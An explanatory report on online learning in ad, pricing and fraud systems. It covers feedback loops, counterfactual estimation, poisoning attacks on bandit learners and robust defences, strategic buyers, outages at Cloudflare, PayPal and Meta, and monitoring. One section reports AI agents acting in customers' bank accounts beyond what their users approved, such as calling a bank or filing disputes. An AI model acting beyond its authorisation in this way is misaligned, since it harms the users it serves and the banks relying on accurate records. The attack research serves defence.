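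A platform can meet this target without helping anyone. If an ad appears 600 times to women and 400 times to men, cutting the women's displays to 400 reduces the variance to zero, but men still see the ad only 400 times. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down. They ran the same ads with and without Meta's system and found that it reduced variance, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money. In their tests, splitting an ad's budget among demographic groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and cost less. They had no access to Meta's internal data, so they could not trace these effects inside the system.

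### Clicking on a scam

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a November 2025 Reuters investigation by Jeff Horwitz into internal Meta documents. According to one document, Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are also likely to see more of them, because the personalisation system is designed to match ads to users' interests.

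Scam ads can create a feature loop, in which the ads a system shows change the user data it uses to choose later ads. A click on a fake investment offer looks like interest in investments, so the next auction favours similar ads. This can happen without any change to the model's weights, because the user's click history has changed. A model that predicts clicks counts the click as a success even though the ad was a scam. The people most likely to be deceived by such ads may therefore see the most of them.

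The evidence for this loop is limited. Reuters gives no figure for how many more scam ads these users see and describes no experiment. Some of the difference could be because scammers were already targeting the same people.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said Meta had cut user reports of scam ads by 58% over 18 months and removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. The article includes no response from him to the claim about clicks.

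According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its software is at least 95% certain of fraud. It charges suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win an auction, a policy it calls "penalty bids". Stone said tests after the policy began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. A penalty can make a scam ad lose auctions even when a user's history favours it, but the misleading click stays in that history.

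### Random traffic and inverse-propensity weighting

A search company can show some ads at random, just as a payment company can release some suspicious payments at random to get the missing labels. If it gave ad B the slot in a random 1% of searches, it would discover the ad's 3% click rate. The lost revenue depends on which ads the random ones replace. If the random ads earned half as much as the usual ones, showing them in 1% of slots would reduce revenue by 0.5%. Searchers would also see more irrelevant ads, and could be exposed to fraud if the company had not screened out scams first.

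The weight of 20 for each released payment was a simple case of inverse-propensity weighting. In the general form, the company records the probability of each random decision, called its propensity, and estimates how a different policy would have performed:

V = (1/n) Σ r_i × π(a_i | x_i) / p(a_i | x_i).

Here n is the number of logged cases, x_i describes case i, a_i is the action the system took and r_i is the result, such as 1 for a click. The old policy took that action with probability p, and the new one would take it with probability π.

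Suppose a company shows an ad to a random half of 1,000 keen shoppers and a random 5% of 1,000 casual ones. The ad gets 50 clicks from the 500 keen shoppers who see it and one from the 50 casual shoppers. The raw click rate is 51/550, or 9.3%, but this overstates the rate the ad would get if everyone saw it, because most of those who saw it were keen shoppers. The weighted estimate counts each keen click twice and the casual click 20 times, which gives 120 clicks from 2,000 people, or 6%.

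Without that single casual click, the estimate would be 5%, and with a second one it would be 7%. The company can reduce this noise by capping the weights, but a cap of 10 would lower the estimate to 5.5%, which is too low if the true rate is 6%. If the system never showed the ad to casual shoppers, no weight could replace the missing data. Wrongly recorded probabilities would also bias the estimate.

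In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) applied causal inference to the ad-placement system of Microsoft's Bing to predict how changes would affect a learning system that interacts with its environment. People or algorithms could then choose changes that would have improved its performance. Such estimates can help a company reject many bad ideas without testing them live. But a simple estimate from logs holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, and advertisers may change their bids once the new policy is live.

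*Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a use of randomised traffic. For a small, fixed share of requests, Pinterest's system decides at random, with equal probability, whether to look for shopping content, so the engineers know every propensity. They train a model to predict the result of each choice and use weighted data to correct its errors, discarding corrections above a set limit. The resulting policy cut searches for shopping content by up to 85% without reducing key shopping activity.

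The randomised dataset was still far smaller than Pinterest's ordinary logs. To estimate the benefit of shopping content, the engineers had to subtract one noisy prediction from another. Where data were sparse, the difference could even have the wrong sign. For the main production policy, they therefore used only the predicted result of showing shopping content, which was more stable but did not measure what the content added.

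## Can outsiders steer what the system learns?

Fraudsters, rival advertisers and trading partners may deliberately distort the data a system learns from, or exploit how it responds to accurate data. Feedback loops also distort the data, without anyone intending it.

In evasion, a fraudster looks for a purchase that the model will misjudge, such as one that resembles the cardholder's usual shopping. This doesn't change the model, and it works against a frozen model as well as an online learner. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so that it later misjudges cases it would otherwise have got right. In strategic exploitation, someone who knows how the learner updates behaves in a way that makes its later decisions profitable for them, without having to falsify anything.

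### Faster updates help both sides

Frequent retraining reduces how long a fraud tactic keeps working. In the card system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, a tactic that works on Monday can be in the training data by Tuesday, whereas a model that is never retrained would keep missing it. But false labels reach the model just as quickly.

The damage from false labels depends on how much weight they get. In the team's 2015 experiments, the investigators' 700 labels counted as much towards the final score as the millions of delayed ones. Thirty-five false labels would be 5% of the investigators' labels but about 0.001% of the delayed ones. However, the investigators' labels are harder to fake because they come from phone calls, whereas a dishonest customer can create a false delayed label by disputing a purchase they made.

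### How little corruption it takes

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied attacks on a learner with bandit feedback in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options, such as ads, and the attacker wants it to keep picking a particular inferior one. They covered two algorithms, upper confidence bound (UCB) and ε-greedy. UCB favours options it has seldom tried. ε-greedy usually picks the option with the best average reward so far and sometimes picks at random, less often as time goes on.

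Let α_t be the amount by which the attacker changes the reward in round t. Jun and colleagues prove that the attacker can make either algorithm pick the target in T − o(T) of T rounds, meaning all but a negligible share, at a total cost of

Σ |α_t| = O(log T).

Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million only doubles log T.

The attack requires little tampering because a good bandit algorithm quickly learns to avoid options that look bad. The attacker lowers the reward whenever the algorithm picks anything but the target. Soon every other option looks worse than the target, so the algorithm rarely picks them and the attacker rarely has to act. Raising the target's reward instead would take far more tampering, since the attacker would have to do it in nearly every round. In a simulation with two options, ε-greedy picked the inferior one 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds under attack and six times without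 it. UCB picked it in all but two of ten million rounds under attack, compared with 156 times without it.

This attacker sees every choice and every true reward, and can change the reward by any amount before the learner receives it. At an ad company, that much access would take an insider or an intruder in the software that matches ads to clicks. Periodic retraining does not rule out such attacks. Jun and colleagues cite work by Ma and others in which the attacker alters stored records before a bandit's next scheduled update.

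Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can alter genuine feedback. Their attacker can only add a limited number of fake records, each within the valid range, such as one to five stars. The attack still succeeds, and the number of fake records it needs, as a share of all rounds, shrinks toward zero over time. Once the UCB algorithm has received enough fake records with low values for an option, it ignores that option for a period that grows exponentially with the number of those records.

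The weaker attacker still has advantages that a company can take away. It can submit feedback on options the learner never picked, but an ad platform that logs its own displays can reject any click that matches none of them. The attack model also assumes that the learner treats fake records like real ones, with no filtering. Making some choices at random may also help. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that make random choices, such as ε-greedy, though Jun and colleagues had already shown that ε-greedy is vulnerable too.

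### Algorithms that limit the damage

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, asked how well a learner can do when most of its data are honest. They measure the total corruption as

C = Σ_t max_a |r̃_t(a) − r_t(a)|,

where r_t(a) is the true reward of option a in round t and r̃_t(a) is the reward after tampering. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so one fully falsified round adds at most 1 to C. Unlike the attacker in Jun and colleagues' paper, this one must decide what to change before it sees the learner's pick, although it knows the probability of each.

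Standard algorithms fail here because they base most of their decisions on a few early observations. If those are false, the learner may drop the best option and never return to it. Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of a learner at different speeds. The slow copies get only a small random share of the rounds, so they see little of the corruption. When a slow copy rules out an option, the faster copies must drop it too. The method does not need to know the total amount of corruption, C, in advance.

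Its regret grows in proportion to C. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that an algorithm with the usual logarithmic regret on clean data cannot avoid this kind of growth on corrupted data. But their bound multiplies C by a factor that is already large when the options are hard to tell apart. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the multiplication with an addition:

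- Lykouris and colleagues: R_T = Õ(K C Σ 1/Δ_a)
- Gupta and colleagues: R_T = O(K C) + Õ(Σ 1/Δ_a)

Here K is the number of options, Δ_a is the gap between the average rewards of the best option and option a, and the tilde means the bound omits logarithmic factors. Suppose there are ten ads, the best ad's average reward is 0.1 higher than that of each other ad, and C is 100. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the older bound is 90,000 and the newer one is 1,090. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), the additive form has become a standard benchmark.

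The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues never permanently drops an option. It works in periods of increasing length and bases each period's choices only on data from the previous one, so the effect of misleading early data fades. The guarantee requires a lot of exploration. With ten options, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure allowed, a learner using the paper's constants would spend about the first 106,000 rounds choosing among all ten equally. A company would probably use smaller constants and give up the formal proof.

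Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why an attacker who sees the learner's pick before tampering can do more harm. Many algorithms give extra weight to the results of options they rarely pick, so if an attacker tampers only with those results, the false data gets the extra weight too. The random release of suspicious payments has this weakness. In the earlier example, one released fraud that nobody reports would count as 20 honest payments. Di and Gu's algorithm has regret of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that describe an option. Even against this attacker, then, the damage grows only in proportion to C.

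These bounds are useful only while C is small compared with the number of rounds, and a large network of bots could make C large. Lykouris, Gupta and their colleagues also assume that average rewards would stay constant without tampering. In a live system, a burst of fake results and a real change in behaviour look alike at first. A learner that waits for more evidence resists fake results better but reacts more slowly to new fraud.

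### One false answer about a price

Pricing is especially vulnerable to manipulation because each customer's answer is only yes or no. Suppose every real customer would pay up to $60, and a seller searches for the best price between $0 and $100 by repeatedly halving the range. The seller starts at $50, and a competitor's fake customer refuses. The seller then searches only below $50, settles just under $50, and loses about $10 on every later sale.

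*Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety check to this search. Before halving the range again, the seller tries the prices at both ends. A sale at $50 shows that customers will pay more than the current range allows, so the seller goes back a step. If up to C answers are false, regret is of order C + log T when the seller knows C, and C + log² T when it does not. Any deterministic pricing rule must lose an amount proportional to C in some cases, because for C rounds false answers can make customers who would pay $67 look exactly like those who would pay $33.

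Real customers may also have a reason to mislead the system. An advertiser that buys from the same exchange thousands of times can refuse a fair price now to get a lower one later. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) points out that this motive disappears if each buyer comes only once and prices depend only on earlier buyers. For repeat buyers, *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) reports that a seller can learn a good price only if buyers value future savings less than present ones. It proposes an algorithm that deters buyers from refusing prices below what the item is worth to them.

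### Selling to a buyer that learns

A seller can also exploit a learning buyer. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a buyer who uses a mean-based algorithm, which chooses actions based on their average results so far. Many common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including standard versions of EXP3 and multiplicative weights.

In their example, restated here in dollars, a seller offers one item in each of 1,200 rounds. The item is worth $1 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $2 in a quarter and $4 in a quarter. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most $1,200 on average. Instead, the seller spends the first 600 rounds giving the item away whenever the buyer bids $4, then charges $4 for it in the remaining 600.

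| Value to the buyer | Gain per purchase while free | Loss per purchase at $4 | When the buyer stops bidding $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $3 | Around round 800 |
| $2 | $2 | $2 | Never, but breaks even only at the end |
| $4 | $4 | $0 | Never |

The buyer keeps overpaying because the free rounds still count in the average. The seller makes a sale in every round from 601 to 800 and earns $800. After that, it sells about half the time and earns another $800, for a total of $1,600. Braverman and colleagues show that a seller with a more elaborate menu of bids can take almost the item's entire value, which is $2,400 here. The buyer can still have no regret in the technical sense, since no fixed bid for each value would have done noticeably better.

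The scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth. In ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, a buyer who wants the most value after costs never needs to do this. If the buyer in the example refuses to overbid, the seller can still earn $1,400 by starting with a high minimum price and lowering it later. But auto-bidders with a target for their average return sometimes overbid on individual items, so the seller may not be protected against them.

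### Which learners resist

Braverman and colleagues also construct a bidding algorithm that resists this exploitation. It compares its results with those of fixed bids and with those of the bids it would have made if the item had been worth less to it. In the example, the second comparison would have shown that when the item was worth $2, the buyer would have done better to stop bidding around round 800, as it did when the item was worth $1. Against a buyer using this algorithm, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

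*Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) showed that a suitable form of gradient descent can also resist exploitation. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, extends this to any no-regret algorithm, provided that the bidder commits to never bidding less for a more valuable item and uses the algorithm to learn what share of its items should get each bid, rather than a separate bid for each value. If all bidders do this, the seller's average revenue can exceed that of the best one-round auction only by an amount that shrinks toward zero over more rounds. This holds even if the seller changes the auction rules every round, as long as a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

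Budget pacing also resists manipulation well. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) analyses how much a rival bidder in a second-price auction could gain by knowing the pacing rule. The controller it studies, like the one described earlier, adjusts its bids in proportion to overspending or underspending. Over T auctions, the rival gains at most on the order of T^(2/3) more than it would against a buyer that responded optimally to each phase of the rival's strategy. For a million auctions, that is about 10,000, or 1% of the number of auctions, ignoring constants. The proof requires that whenever the pacing bidder's value is positive, it is not tiny compared with the rival's. Without that condition, the rival can profit much more from the time the controller takes to adjust.

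A guarantee against manipulation that holds for one learner may not hold for several. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains that nobody can manipulate a no-swap-regret learner in a finite game where the players know each other's payoffs, but that this guarantee needs stronger conditions in other games. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example in which a third player can manipulate two such learners together.

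### Fake clicks and false disputes

The papers on attacking bandits do not document a poisoning attack on a deployed fraud, pricing or ad system. Jun and colleagues rely on proofs and simulations, and Zeng and colleagues add tests on real datasets. Lykouris and colleagues use click fraud to motivate their model but do not measure it. The lack of documented cases does not show that such attacks are rare, because a company has little reason to publicise one and could mistake poisoned data for ordinary drift.

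The evidence of strategic behaviour is somewhat better. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* cites empirical work that found buyers acting strategically in search-ad auctions, at a cost to the seller. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's Bing in which most bidders behaved much like no-regret learners. This finding makes their model of the buyer more plausible but doesn't show that any seller has exploited such buyers.

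Lykouris and colleagues describe a bot that repeatedly runs searches that bring up a competitor's ad and never clicks on it. If such bots accounted for 5% of the yarn shop's displays in the earlier auction and the model learned from all of them, the shop's predicted click rate would eventually fall by 5%, enough to give the slot to its competitor. Fake clicks raise the predicted rate and also cost the advertiser money. Refunding the advertiser doesn't correct the model unless the platform also removes the fake clicks from its training data.

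If a merchant proves that a customer made a purchase and later falsely disputed it, the payment company has to correct the training label as well as return the money. Otherwise the model learns to treat honest purchases that resemble it as suspicious.

### When customers send an AI agent

In October 2026, Axios reported that large US banks had found unvetted AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, most of this activity seems to come from customers who gave an agent their login details. The Axios reporter told CBS News that some agents had apparently done things their users had not approved, such as calling a bank with a complaint.

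Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that banks find it hard to tell customer-authorised agents from rogue ones. Many banks give certain AI tools read-only access to account data. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, told investors that the bank would not let in just any outside agent, because of the risk to clients and the bank. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no unauthorised agent activity on its platforms. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said most of the cases appeared to involve agents that users had authorised and were "in no way cyberattacks".

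Much of this coverage relies on one Axios report and the banks' own accounts, and CBS News gives no figures for losses or affected customers. The coverage does not show that agents have caused a rise in fraud or misled a fraud model.

Agents could still make fraud labels less reliable. A program that logs in with a customer's password and moves money may look much like a thief using a stolen password. If a bank blocks all such activity, it will not learn which agents were harmless, which is the selective-labels problem again. If it lets them in, it has to decide how to label an agent's payment that the customer did not approve. Calling it fraud could teach the model to block agents that customers want to use, while calling it genuine could teach the model to ignore signs of a stolen password. An agent that files disputes without asking its user could also add false fraud labels to the training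 data, even if nobody intends to attack the model.

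## What happened when live systems failed?

A live system can fail without any attacker. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, had a major outage on 18 November 2025 because its own software kept producing a faulty file. Its engineers initially suspected an attack.

### Cloudflare: a list that grew too long

Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot, and its customers use the scores to decide which bots to block. The model needs a file listing its features, as Cloudflare (2025) explains in its account of the outage. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and the company sent each new version to its whole network to respond quickly to new bots.

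At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query asked for the columns of a certain table without naming the database that held it. After the change, it also returned columns from an underlying database, so the file filled up with duplicates. The software that routes traffic had room for 200 features, which had seemed generous because the model used only about 60. (Cloudflare describes the file as doubling or more than doubling, but 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed 200.)

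The new version of the routing software crashed and returned an error page for any traffic that needed a bot score. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked the request as a likely bot. Customers on the old version who blocked bots therefore turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

The first errors reached websites at 11:28. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 and engineers started investigating a minute later, but they took much longer to find the cause. Cloudflare was changing its database one part at a time, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on where it ran. The network kept failing and recovering as good and bad files alternated, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence.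 The team spent about an hour and a half on a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the broken routing software.

Engineers stopped the automatic distribution of new files at 14:24, almost three hours after the first errors. The system had produced about 35 files in that time. The engineers replaced the bad file with an earlier copy, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also dates the start to about 11:30. But Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published a month later, puts the outage at only about two hours and ten minutes.

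People couldn't reach the websites, so the owners lost visitors and probably sales. Most customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, so they had no easy way to change their settings.

The software failed before it could use the model's weights properly, so learning did not cause this outage. But the rapid updates that kept the system current also spread the fault, and the constant supply of new files made the fault harder to diagnose.

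### Fail open, fail closed or keep the old file

When a check breaks, the software around it fails open if it lets all traffic through and fails closed if it blocks all traffic. Cloudflare's new routing software in effect failed closed, since visitors got an error page when it could not produce a bot score. The old version did neither, because it produced a score of zero, which blocked visitors to some sites and had no effect at others, depending on each site's rules.

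Another option is to "fail stale", which means continuing to use the last working version. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that its bot detection would now reject an unreadable file and keep the previous one, or fail open if there was none. The company also releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear, so a similar file should affect only a small percentage of traffic. These changes also respond to a second outage, on 5 December 2025, which affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Both outages involved code written as if its input would always be valid.

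Failing stale works well for a feature list that is a few hours old. It doesn't help if the software that applies the list has stopped working, in which case the company has to choose between failing open and failing closed.

For a payment filter, the choice depends on how much fraud there is. Let p be the share of payments that are fraudulent, L the average loss from a fraud and g the profit on an honest sale. Failing open costs pL per payment and failing closed costs (1 − p)g, so failing open is cheaper when

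p < g / (g + L).

If an honest sale earns $10 and a fraud costs $100, as in the earlier example of false declines, blocking all payments loses less money than allowing them only when more than about 9% are fraudulent. Stripe's estimate is one fraud per 1,000 payments. At that rate, a breakdown that let through 100,000 payments would allow about 100 frauds and cost $10,000. Blocking all 100,000 payments would give up about $1 million in profit, although some customers would come back later.

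But the fraud rate might not stay at one in 1,000. If fraudsters discovered that the filter was down, they could push the rate above 9%. The formula also counts only the merchant's money and leaves out the people whose accounts the fraudsters charge.

### PayPal: a weekend without fraud checks

The payment company PayPal can collect money from a customer's bank account by direct debit, under a standing permission called a mandate. According to KPMG (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, PayPal's internal checks normally examine every debit before it goes to the banks and remove those with unauthorised or faulty mandates. In late August 2025, these checks were inactive from a Friday evening until Monday morning, so all debits went to the banks, including highly implausible ones for millions of euros.

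An error in a system update apparently disabled PayPal's fraud controls briefly. The news aggregator Particle.news attributes this explanation to the company in *PayPal Glitch Fixed as German Banks Work Through Blocked Debits*. An aggregator's summary is weak evidence, but KPMG also points to a technical fault or internal system error and says there is no sign so far of human error. Neither account makes clear whether the update changed a model, a rule or the software that runs them.

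When PayPal's checks failed, they let payments through unchecked, and banks responded by halting PayPal payments, which stopped honest payments along with suspicious ones. Reuters, citing a newspaper report, said that lenders flagged millions of suspicious debits and halted the payments on the Monday (*German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, Business Recorder). TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* names BayernLB, Helaba and DZ Bank among the banks that reportedly did so.

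The amount involved is uncertain. The figure of more than €10 billion comes from the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a German newspaper, which did not specify its sources. An anonymous banking source told Reuters that the total was between hundreds of millions and billions of euros. PayPal confirmed a "temporary service interruption" that affected some transactions. Germany's savings banks association confirmed that unauthorised debits had significantly affected payments, particularly in Germany.

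Most of the money was not lost, whatever the total. In PayPal's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the chief financial officer said the disruption had cut transaction margin growth by 1.5 percentage points, largely because the company set money aside for transaction losses. Transaction margin is roughly the revenue left after the costs and losses of handling payments. PayPal's *PYPL 3Q 25 Earnings Release* (2025) lists a transaction margin of $3,654 million for the same quarter a year earlier, so 1.5 points is about $55 million. That would be around half a percent of the €10 billion.

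Merchants had to wait for their money, and bank staff processed a backlog of blocked debits by hand. Some customers wrongly received notices that their accounts had insufficient funds. Particle.news' *PayPal Credits Affected German Users €10 as Banks Flag Suspicious Debits* reports PayPal's claim that the failure directly affected under 5% of its German users. It also reports that scammers used the confusion to send phishing messages.

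The failure could have affected later learning, though nothing public suggests that learning caused it. If PayPal's models counted every debit that a bank returned as a sign of fraud, the next round of training data would have included many honest customers falsely labelled as fraudulent. A company can avoid this by excluding the affected days from its training data, much as advertisers use data exclusions after a tracking fault. No public evidence shows whether PayPal needed to do this.

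### Meta: cost caps that stopped applying

An advertiser on Meta can set a daily budget and a cost cap, which limits how much it pays for each result, such as $20.80 per sale. Many advertisers rely on the cap to control spending and set the budget much higher than they expect to spend, because any extra sales at the capped price would be profitable. According to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*, the budget can be 10 to 20 times the planned amount.

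Early on a Sunday in April 2023, Meta's ad system stopped applying advertisers' cost caps. It bought nearly worthless ad displays at very high prices, and advertisers quickly exceeded their daily budgets by 25%. One advertiser with a daily budget of $50,000 usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday. At 9 a.m. he found frantic messages from his agency. The account had spent $60,000 that morning, with no sign of sales or site visits.

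Budget pacing may explain why the money was spent so fast. Without the cost cap, a controller with a $50,000 target could keep raising its bids until it had spent that much. Meta has not published how pacing and the cost cap interacted, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Its sales representatives told advertisers that a tool for directing people from websites to apps was at least partly responsible.

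The limit on total daily spending seems to have held. An agency executive told AdExchanger that Meta's system may spend up to 125% of a daily budget, which is $62,500 for this account. Meta could therefore correctly say that the account had stayed within its limit, even though it had spent at least 20 times its usual amount. The advertiser had treated the budget only as a backstop, so it was far too high to replace the cost cap.

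By some estimates, Meta's systems overspent by tens of millions of dollars in a few hours. Advertisers initially paid for the overspending and didn't know whether they would get refunds. A small business that expects to spend $50,000 only when sales are high may not have the cash to pay the bill without those sales.

It is unclear whether learning contributed. The bidding software clearly went wrong too, and a model could have overestimated the value of those displays. A working cost cap would have limited the damage from either a bad model or a software fault. When the cap failed, the software kept bidding without it. If the software had stopped bidding whenever it could not apply the cap, advertisers would have lost a morning of ads. In February 2024, advertisers again reported budgets running out within hours.

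### When training itself breaks the model

Learning can also fail when the data are correct and the surrounding software works as designed. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a recurring problem in the models that rank recommended videos on YouTube. During training, the model's loss (its measure of error) would suddenly shoot up, which is called loss divergence.

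Sometimes the loss recovers by itself, and the model ends up about as good as one that never had the problem. In a full divergence, the loss never recovers and the model's AUC falls to 0.5, which means its ranking is no better than chance. In one example, the model was healthy at training step 198,700, slightly worse at step 198,800 and useless by step 198,900.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to taking steps that are too large where the loss curve is steep. With a single weight w and a loss of αw²/2, where α measures the steepness, each update gives

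w ← (1 − ηα) w.

The weight gets closer to its best value, zero, only if the learning rate η is below 2/α. If α is 20 and η is 0.09, each step multiplies the weight by −0.8, so it overshoots zero but gets closer every time. If new data raise α to 25, the same learning rate multiplies the weight by −1.25, so the learner becomes unstable and the weight moves further from zero with every step.

Models that train on a stream are especially vulnerable to this. Their data keep changing, and Tang and colleagues think sudden changes can make the loss curve steeper. These models also need a high learning rate to keep up with new data, so engineers can't simply use a very low one. Ranking models also usually make several kinds of prediction with shared layers, so a bad prediction for one task can disrupt those layers and make the other predictions worse.

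More training doesn't repair a fully diverged model. In the example, the gradients in a shared layer became extremely small after the model diverged, so further updates hardly changed the layer's weights. Engineers have to restart the model from an earlier checkpoint.

The usual protection is gradient clipping, which shrinks an update when the gradient's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared values) exceeds a limit. This can miss a large change in a few weights. In a layer of 10,000 weights, each with a gradient of 0.01, the overall size is 1. If one weight's gradient jumps a hundredfold to 1, the overall size rises only to about 1.41.

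Tang and colleagues therefore designed a method called Clippy, which looks for the weight with the largest proposed change relative to its current size. If r_i is the adjusted gradient for weight i, the method multiplies the whole layer's update by

σ = min{1, min_i (λ_rel |w_i| + λ_abs) / (η |r_i|)}.

In the experiments, λ_rel was 0.5 and λ_abs was 0.01, so no weight could change by more than half its size plus 0.01 in one step. For example, a weight of 0.2 could change by at most 0.11. If its update was 1.1, every update in that layer would shrink to a tenth of its size.

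The team tested Clippy on simplified models trained on YouTube data. Without any protection, models of all three sizes diverged. Clippy kept all three stable even at twice the original learning rate. On the most complex model it reached an AUC of 72.37%, compared with 72.27% for ordinary gradient clipping, which needed the lower rate. Tang and colleagues consider a gain of 0.1 points very significant for this model, but they repeated each test only three times. They have since put Clippy into some of YouTube's production models.

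These models train on examples picked at random from a window that moves through the data in rough time order, so they are not strictly online learners. The same risk of divergence probably applies to ad models, because Google's click model also trains on a stream with AdaGrad, the update rule used in these experiments. A diverged model may keep producing valid numbers between 0 and 1, so a system that stops only when training cannot continue might miss the failure. Checking a model's quality before release would catch the divergence but wouldn't prevent it.

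### Learning, configuration or missing limits

The table groups these failures with the Amazon textbook and the Sydney surge fares from earlier sections.

| Main cause | Failures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Learning itself | Loss divergence in YouTube's ranking models | 1 |
| Data, configuration or a software update | Cloudflare in November 2025; PayPal, if the reports of an update error are right | 2 |
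| A limit that was missing or did not apply | Meta in April 2023; the $23.7 million textbook; Uber's fares in Sydney | 3 |

The table omits Meta's 2024 overspending because advertisers' complaints alone can't establish what caused it. Only one failure clearly came from learning, and it is the only one without a documented effect on the public. Tang and colleagues warn that releasing a broken model has catastrophic effects for users, but they don't report a case in which YouTube released one.

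Six cases are too few to estimate how often learning causes failures, and the selection favours failures that outsiders could see. People notice error pages and a $60,000 bill immediately. A seller stuck at $35 when the best price is $25 gets accurate sales forecasts and has no incident to report, so the six cases probably underrepresent failures of learning.

Companies also choose how much to disclose. Cloudflare published a timeline and the code that crashed. PayPal told investors how the disruption affected its margin, but described the cause to Reuters only as a service interruption. Regulators may know more. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, said it was in close contact with the institutions involved, according to heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*. But Luxembourg's regulator supervises PayPal's European business.

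## How can people supervise a model that updates faster than they can review it?

A model can keep answering every request while its predictions get steadily worse, so people may not see anything unusual. Meta (2024) makes this point about its ad models, and considers a service with inaccurate predictions unreliable even when it is available. To supervise such a model, people first need a measure of its errors that keeps up with its updates.

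### Scoring each example before learning from it

An online learner has to make a prediction before it can compute an error, so recording that prediction takes almost no extra computation. McMahan and colleagues evaluated Google's click model with a method called progressive validation, which uses these predictions. The system scores each example with the weights it had before it saw the label, adds the error to a running total and only then updates the weights. Since every new example is tested this way, the test always covers the latest traffic.

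The score is hard to read by itself. A common measure is log loss, which for one example is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

If 2% of ads get clicks, a model that correctly predicts 2% for every ad has an average loss of about 0.098. If the click rate rises to 3% and the model follows it perfectly, its loss rises 37% to 0.135, even though nothing is wrong with the model. Engineers therefore compare two models on the same examples instead of comparing today's score with last week's.

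Progressive validation also uses the same labels as training. If tracking code counts every purchase twice, the model learns to predict the doubled count and still scores well. Fraud labels arrive weeks after the model makes its decisions, so a fraud model's score measures a version that is weeks old.

An average over all traffic can also hide errors that cancel out. *Field-aware Calibration* (2019) proposes field-level calibration error, which measures bias separately for each value of a chosen field, such as country or device.

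 One way to write this measure is

error = (1/N) Σ_z |Σ (y_i − p_i)|,

where the inner sum covers the examples in segment z and N is the number of all examples. Suppose a model predicts a 10% click rate for everyone. On 10,000 mobile displays the true rate is 15%, so the model misses 500 clicks. On 40,000 desktop displays the true rate is 8.75%, so it expects 500 clicks too many. The overall bias is zero, but the error by segment is 1,000/50,000, or 2 percentage points.

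Checking finer segments catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. With 1,000 segments and a test that goes off by chance 5% of the time, engineers would get about 50 false alarms at every check. Correcting the predictions also changes the data that arrive next, as McMahan and Muralidharan (2012) point out in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*.

### A frozen copy for comparison

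Meta's engineers compare each new snapshot of a model with others because model quality is hard to judge in absolute terms, according to Meta's *Improving Reliability through Data-driven Engineering and Culture Changes* (2023). If a company compares each snapshot only with the previous one, it can miss a slow decline. For example, if the check tolerates a loss of 1% and each hourly snapshot is 0.1% worse than the last, the model will be almost 10% worse after 100 hours without failing a check.

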